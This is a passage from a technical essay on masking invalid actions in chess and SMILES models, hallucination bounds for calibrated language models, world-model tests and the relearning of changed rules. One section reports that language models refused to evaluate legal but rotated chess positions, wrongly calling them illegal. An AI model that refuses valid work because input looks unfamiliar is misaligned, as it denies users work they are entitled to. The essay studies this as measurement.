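|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mask) | 0 | 5% |
| 6.3 | −0.0506 | 0.01% |
| 20 | −0.0493 | About one in ten billion |
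| 100 | −0.0413 | About 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 100,000,000 | +10,000 | Too small to store |
| Infinity (hard mask) | Infinite | 0 |

Subtracting 20 adds 0.002 nats of loss from the mistakes and still keeps nearly all of the gain. The best value is about 6.3. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that the loss is lowest when the probability left on excluded moves equals ε, so the model is calibrated about its own mask. A hard mask is the best choice for a predictor only if the mask makes no mistakes, because ε is then 0 and the log loss keeps falling as c increases.

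A hard mask is better for a program that plays chess. With the soft mask that predicts best, the program would pick an excluded move about once in 10,000 turns, and nearly all of those moves would be illegal. The same network can use a soft mask for prediction and a hard one for play.

### A predictor with zeros only for illegal moves

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) describes a program that predicts the moves of strong players on Lichess. It uses Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves at a given playing strength, and selects the 16 moves with the highest Maia-3 probabilities. A chess engine such as Stockfish can evaluate these moves, and a small additional network uses the evaluations to adjust their logits. The program then applies softmax over only the legal moves, so illegal moves get a probability of exactly zero. Legal moves outside the top 16 keep their original logits and still get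 a positive probability.

A simpler design that gave zero probability to every move outside the top 16 would have had infinite log loss on the test data. Carlson found that players rated 3000 or higher chose one of the 16 in 99.7% of cases. At that rate, about 110 of their 36,650 decisions in the test data would have had zero probability. With the actual design, Matilda's log loss on these players' blitz games was 18.5% lower than Maia-3's. Its most probable move matched the player's move 66.1% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3.

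The results also help check the zeros for illegal moves. Carlson reports finite improvements over 1,559,785 test decisions, so no recorded move had zero probability unless the program dropped such cases or stored a large finite loss for them. If it did neither, the mask wrongly excludes fewer than about 2 moves in a million, by the rule of three. This bound applies to games on a server, and Matilda's zeros would sometimes be wrong if it predicted moves at a real board.

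### Calibrated language models and false statements

A softmax language model can produce any text of limited length, including false statements, but this alone doesn't determine how often it will produce them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a minimum rate for certain kinds of false statements, which researchers call hallucinations.

Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, whose truth nobody could work out from other facts. A model learns from n statements drawn from a true distribution p and then generates statements with its own distribution g. It is calibrated if, among all the statements to which g gives the same probability z, the average probability under p is also z. The argument is easiest to follow for a model that gives every unseen statement the same probability:

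1. If 20% of the training statements occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate gives unseen facts a total probability of about 20%.
2. To be calibrated, the model has to give unseen statements about 20% as well.
3. The data provide no way to tell which unseen statements are true.
4. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for each fact, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

The general result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

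g(H) ≥ MF − Mis − 3 exp(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

Here g(H) is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, MF is the share of training statements that occurred exactly once, and Mis measures how far the model is from being calibrated. There are at least exp(s) falsehoods for every fact. With MF at 20%, perfect calibration, a million falsehoods per fact, a million training statements and δ = 0.01, the lower bound on g(H) is about 19%. A model that only repeated its training statements would never generate a falsehood, but its miscalibration would be about 20%, which cancels MF in the bound.

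The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one statement of the relevant kind, and all the training statements are true.
- The world doesn't change, and the training statements are independent draws from p.
- The model generates text without a prompt.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- After training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and has the same expected probability under p. The proof also works with a weaker version that limits how much unseen statements can differ.

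Errors in the training data would probably lead the model to make more mistakes, so assuming perfect data strengthens the result. The result depends mainly on the assumption about unseen statements, which fails whenever the truth of a new statement follows from a pattern. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic.

Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple language models on 10,000 facts about films for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration rose too, which may explain why the rate of false statements rose only about half as fast as the share of such facts. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced false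 statements by up to 40%. This is good evidence for a trade-off between calibration and avoiding false statements, though in small and controlled settings.

### The follow-up with classification

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theorem to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They also connected it to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half the examples in this task are valid statements drawn from the training distribution p, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. A language model can serve as the classifier by calling a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid statements, the result is

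error rate of the model ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − d

where d is the difference between the total probability that the model and p give to the statements above the threshold. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Twice the misclassification rate is the share of errors above the threshold plus the probability under p of valid statements at or below it.
2. Each error above the threshold adds 1/|E| to that share, and the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. The share is therefore no larger than the model's probability of generating an error above the threshold.
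3. The probability that p gives to valid statements at or below the threshold is at most d more than the model's total probability there.
4. That total consists of errors, which count towards the model's error rate, and valid statements, which have at most |V|/|E| between them.

Cross-entropy training tends to make d small. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that d is the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so d is zero at a minimum if the model can rescale its probabilities this way.

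The result guarantees errors only when a model classifies poorly. A model cannot classify birthdays well if they are absent from the training data, but it can learn the patterns of spelling.

### Objections

Calibration is a standard for predictions, whereas a model that answers questions is choosing what to say. Kalai and Vempala make this distinction. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" if people often type it, but a model that invents an account of somebody's lunch is usually wrong. They don't conclude that false statements are inevitable, because further training can reduce them, though it makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This program makes no false statements, but it isn't calibrated.

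However, a system that refuses to answer gives up the chance to be right. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) observes that a system can avoid all errors by never answering, so the question is how many inputs it can answer correctly. How refusing affects a system's score also depends on how people grade the answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess improves the expected score. If a wrong answer lost 9 points and a right one earned 1, a guess with an 80% chance of being right would lose 1 point on average. Never making such a guess would then not lower the expected score, which is the condition for a justified zero in a choice.

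Giving up calibration isn't enough to rule out falsehoods. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data. Suppose there are at most K facts and |U| unseen statements, all equally likely to be true. Any one unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/|U|, so if the model gives positive probability to even one, there is a probability of at least 1 − K/|U| that it can generate a falsehood. With 1,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9999%. Under these assumptions, only a model that never goes beyond its training data is safe.

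In this framework, a fact is anything the training source could produce, and everything else counts as false. A correct new deduction therefore counts as a hallucination if the source would never state it. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no notion of meaning, and suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce errors while the model continues to produce new statements. In their experiment with models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the rate of new statements closely tracked the rate of errors. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment doesn't show how often new statements are untrue.

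### Why the theorem doesn't apply to legal moves

When a program can compute validity, unseen actions are not all equally likely to be valid. Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves, of which 20 appear in the training record and the other ten have a total probability of 1%. A model that knew nothing about the rules could give the recorded moves their true probabilities and spread the remaining 1% evenly over AlphaZero's other 4,652 outputs. Only ten of those outputs are legal moves, so illegal moves would get 99.8% of that 1%.

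A model with a rules engine could spread the same 1% over the ten legal moves and give the illegal ones exactly zero. Both models are calibrated for a server's records by the definition Kalai and Vempala use. The one with the rules engine can play moves it has never seen, and none of them will be illegal. It also never needs to refuse to answer, since a player always has a legal move until the game is over.

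The exemption covers only what the engine can check. If a language model writes a report of a chess game and a mask keeps the moves in it legal, the report can still give the wrong birthday for one of the players.

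## Unfamiliar situations and changed rules

Without a rules engine, a program must rely on its network to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones. In a kind of position that training left out, the network can assign illegal moves low probability only by generalizing from other positions. Marosi and Antal tested how well chess models generalize in this way by withholding replies to check during training. Most of the models had between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the models received complete games as input, but the training loss skipped some or all of the moves that players made while in check. Other models were trained only on the games without any checks, which made up about 9% of the collection.

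The table compares two models with 64 million parameters. The first row gives the probability they assign to moves that would be legal if the king were not in check, such as the pawn move to g4 in the earlier example.

| Measure in positions with a check | All replies in the loss | No replies in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on moves that ignore the check | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Most probable legal reply is the one the player chose | 68% | 64% |

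Choosing among the legal replies at random would match the player's move 30% of the time. The second model had therefore learned which legal replies were good, but it still gave about half its probability to moves that left the king in check. Further training on other positions didn't reduce this share, which stayed between 0.46 and 0.50.

The models that were never trained on a check also learned something about king safety. Marosi and Antal looked for pairs of positions in which the same two moves swap legality, so a ranking that ignored the board would be wrong on at least one. The models ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million, compared with 93% to 97% for models with full training. Some of this learning came from positions where the king was not in check but a move would expose it. When Marosi and Antal also removed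 those positions from the loss, the estimated contribution of the remaining data fell by 63%, compared with 33% or 19% when they removed random groups of positions.

### How many examples a rule needs

Marosi and Antal also derived how the result depends on the fraction f of replies that stay in the loss. The odds of a legal reply are the probability of legal moves divided by that of moves that leave the king under attack. For models that predict the rest of the data equally well,

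odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The derivation assumes that the prediction in a new position is a weighted average of what similar training positions taught:

1. Recorded replies to check are always legal, so they add weight to legal moves in proportion to f.
2. Other positions add a fixed weight to both legal and illegal moves.
3. The legal total therefore grows linearly with f, while the illegal total stays the same.

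Suppose the odds of a legal move are 50 to 1 when the loss includes all replies and 0.74 to 1 when it includes none, so that legal moves get 98% of the probability in the first case and 43% in the second. If the loss includes a tenth of the replies, the odds are 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.74 = 5.7 to 1, and legal moves get 85%. Illegal moves would get zero probability only if the other positions gave them no weight.

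The formula predicted the results of 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.039 in the logarithm of the odds. Its typical errors were much larger for most of the other skills tested, between 0.26 and 1.7, unless extra parameters were fitted.

### A valid symbol with almost no probability

Withholding examples can also suppress a valid action. Marosi and Antal trained models on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. The same digit marks the atoms where a ring opens and closes, so C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms. For one model, the training loss skipped every closing digit. Where a ring should close, this model assigned a probability of 0.0004 to the correct digit, 0.74 to another atom and 0.23 to the start of a branch.

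Both errors have the same cause. Each network followed patterns from the rest of its training data, where ordinary chess moves are legal and another atom often comes next in a SMILES string. As a result, the chess network left some probability on illegal moves, and the SMILES network gave too little to the digit needed to close a ring. Penalties can also suppress valid actions, but nothing penalised the digit here. Deleting every symbol with a probability below 0.001 would have made it impossible for the SMILES network to close a ring correctly.

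When Marosi and Antal put the closing digits back into the loss, the correct digit's probability rose to 0.043 after one optimiser step, 0.36 after two and 0.60 after twelve.

### What relearning costs and what it teaches

The chess models also recovered quickly. In the 64-million-parameter model, the probability on moves that ignored the check fell from 0.48 to 0.14 within eight steps after the replies returned. Marosi and Antal measured how much data a model needed to reach a total probability of 0.6 on legal moves in positions with a check. Models that started from the most advanced checkpoints needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% of the data that a new model of the same size needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% including the 50 steps that prepared the optimiser. The target is low, since a model could reach it with a probability of 0.4 still on illegal moves.

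To check that the saving was specific to the withheld skill, they replaced the correct replies with a fixed scrambling of the move labels. A new model learned this artificial rule about as fast as the real rule, but the partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for it as for the real one. Their general knowledge of chess had evidently prepared them for the real rule.

Marosi and Antal trained some models on replies to check and then removed the skill, for example by training them to predict those replies badly. Models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the target as models that had lost it. When the skill had been removed by training models to predict badly, ordinary training without any replies to check restored much of it within 12 steps. A designer who suppresses a forbidden action this way might therefore see it return after unrelated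 training.

Marosi and Antal took a model that had never seen a check and trained it on 3,072 replies to check, all of one kind. The model didn't learn the whole rule for answering check. A knight's check can't be blocked, because a knight jumps over other pieces. The table shows the total probability the model gave to legal moves in new positions.

| Training examples | Checks by a knight | Checks that only a block can answer |
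|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Replies to knight checks | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Blocks | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary moves | 0.62 | 0.35 |

The model learned to block no better from replies to knight checks than from ordinary moves. It seems to have learned which replies work against a knight rather than the general rule that the king must not remain under attack. This result comes from one run per kind of example and only 92 positions that required a block.

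### Whether a model tracks the state

A model can choose legal moves without tracking the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 regardless of the board chooses a legal move in more than 99% of states.

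Vafa and colleagues proposed two tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the allowed continuations should differ. A strict version would require the model to give positive probability to every valid continuation and zero to all others. Every softmax model would fail it, so they count a continuation as allowed if each of its steps has a probability above 0.01.

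They applied the tests to models that learned from turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly all of the turns these models ranked first were valid, but a model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 for treating two routes to the same state alike. The 0.01 probability threshold may explain part of this, since a valid but inefficient turn can easily fall below it. That explanation is weaker for a model trained on random routes, which include inefficient turns, and that model still scored only 0.50.

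The failures matter when something forces the model off its usual route. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's turn with the valid turn it had ranked lowest. The model trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its routes validly without these detours, 66% with detours at 1% of turns, and 6% with detours at 10%. The model trained on random routes still completed 51% with detours at 75% of turns. Training that includes inefficient turns seems to make a model much more robust to them.

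In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested 24 chess models against an opponent that tried to provoke illegal moves. The opponent played whichever legal move led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply, and the model always played its most probable move. All 24 models made illegal moves, although those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests.

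The table shows how often a model trained on 16 million Lichess games made an illegal move at some point in the game.

| Start of the game | Opponent plays random legal moves | Opponent tries to provoke an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 11% | About 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The model had looked reliable mainly because its games stayed close to familiar ones. Some failures in the study, however, reflect the length of the game rather than an unfamiliar board. Training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the 24 models became unreliable as soon as a game exceeded that length. These included models that Balogh and Jelasity had trained to predict all the legal moves in a position instead of only the recorded one.

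They also used a probe to read the board from each model's last layer. In one experiment, the opponent chose moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. Only 19% of the illegal moves the Lichess model then made would have been legal on the board the probe read, so misreading the board can't explain the rest. This doesn't refute Karvonen's evidence that editing a model's internal board changes its moves, because a model may have finished using the board before the last layer.

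Models that receive the board directly seem to make fewer illegal moves in unfamiliar positions. The network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* is given the current position instead of the moves that led to it. Its training data excluded positions that require a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. Without a mask, its top move was legal in all 1,000 ordinary test positions and in 97.2% of those with extra pieces. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice.

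### Illegal positions and legal ones that look wrong

General language models also make both kinds of error when they judge whole positions. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 500 illegal chess positions, for example with two white kings or a white pawn on the first row. The prompt told the models to check each position and return no evaluation if it was illegal. The share they rejected varied widely:

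- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 96.0%
- GPT-5.1: 90.0%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 79.2%
- Kimi K2 Turbo: 74.0%
- Grok 4.1 Fast: 55.6%
- DeepSeek Chat: 44.2%

A model that rejected every position would score 100% on this test, so errors on legal positions matter too. Hu and colleagues also rotated 500 legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which keeps them legal. The six models declined to evaluate the rotated positions 1,367 times out of 3,000, up from 355 before the rotation. In 1,324 of those 1,367 cases, the model called the position illegal or impossible, and 818 times it wrongly gave the reason that one side had more than one king.

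The answers date from November 2025, so newer models may do better. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, and the providers may have added their own filters. The test also measures refusals rather than probabilities. Still, it shows that a model can judge something illegal because it looks unfamiliar, much as the SMILES model gave a valid symbol almost no probability.

### Chess with different rules

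A change in the rules can turn an illegal move into a legal one. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* studied nine variants of chess. Three restrict players' moves by banning castling, banning it for the first ten moves, or limiting pawns to one square at a time. Another makes stalemate a win instead of a draw. The other five allow moves that standard chess forbids:

- In Torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board.
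- In Semi-torpedo chess, they can do so from their second or third row.
- In Pawn-back chess, pawns can move back one square, but not behind their starting row.
- In Pawn-sideways chess, pawns can also move one square sideways.
- In Self-capture chess, players can capture their own pieces.

If the rules allowed self-capture, White would have a fourth legal reply in the king-in-check position. The king could take its own pawn on g2, which Black doesn't attack. AlphaZero's list already has an output for moving one square diagonally from h1 to g2.

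A shorter list of outputs can rule out new moves altogether. In Torpedo chess, a pawn could jump from b6 to b8 and become a rook. The list of 1,858 outputs includes promotions to a rook only from the seventh row, so this move would have zero probability whatever the network's weights.

DeepMind trained a new AlphaZero network from scratch for each chess variant, with the same settings and a million training steps. The results therefore show that the learning method works under different rules. The experiments did not test how quickly a network trained on standard chess would adapt, because no network had to raise the probability of a move that training under other rules had suppressed.

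Changing which moves are legal also changes the value of other moves. In one position from the variant where pawns can move only one square at a time, Black moves a knight to a5. In standard chess this looks like a mistake, because a white pawn could advance two squares to b4 and attack two knights at once. In the variant, the pawn needs two moves to get there. A network trained on standard chess and given a mask for the new rule would immediately stop making two-square pawn moves, but it would probably still undervalue the knight move.

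### Changing a rule in a mask, a classifier or the weights

The work needed to change a rule depends on where the program stores it.

| Where the rule is stored | To ban a legal move | To allow an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Edit the mask, and the probability is zero at once | Edit the mask, and the existing logit determines the probability |
| Learned validity classifier | Retrain the classifier, since the move stays available until then | Retrain the classifier, since the move keeps a probability of zero until then |
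| Policy's weights | Retrain the policy, which lowers the probability but not to zero | Retrain the policy, which may take long if the probability is tiny |

Editing the mask is the easiest way to handle a rule change, but the initial probability of a newly legal move may not reflect how good the move is. If the training loss left out masked moves, the probability of the king's capture on g2 could be high or low. If the loss covered every output, the probability would start near zero.

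When the rules change, a validity classifier needs new labels. A simulator with the new rules can supply them for every action in every state, including actions that the policy never tries. If the program can learn about validity only by trying actions, it has to ignore its predicted mask occasionally. Otherwise it never tries the actions that the classifier has ruled out, and it can't find out that they have become valid.

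If the rules are stored in the policy's weights, a new ban is easier to learn than a new permission. When castling is banned, for example, the penalty has a strong effect at first because the old policy castles often. A newly legal move starts with a low probability, and under policy-gradient training its logit changes in proportion to that probability, so the policy is slow to start using it.

### How a tiny probability slows relearning

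Training on examples doesn't have this problem. Suppose there are two actions with separate logits, and a new rule gives the first a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. If p is the first action's probability and the learning rate is 1, one step changes the gap between the two logits as follows:

- Training on an example of the first action raises its logit relative to the other by 2(1 − p).
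- An exact policy-gradient step raises it by 2p(1 − p).

The table shows how many steps each method needs to bring the action's probability to at least 50%.

| Starting probability | Training on examples | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 5 | About 1,250 |
| One in a million | 8 | About 500,000 |
| One in a hundred billion | 13 | About 50 billion |

The number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/p when the program learns from examples, but with 1/p itself when it uses the policy gradient. A program that estimates the gradient from its own actions must also try the action before it can earn the reward. Marosi and Antal gave their SMILES model the correct answers as examples, so its fast recovery doesn't show that learning from rewards would be as fast. Adam and shared weights could change the numbers in the table considerably.

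AlphaZero's search could avoid most of this delay. Once the rules engine allows a move, the random noise at the root applies to it too, so the search would sometimes examine it. If the move turned out to be good, the network would learn it from examples. MuZero would also need to learn what the move does, because its dynamics network would never have been trained on the result.
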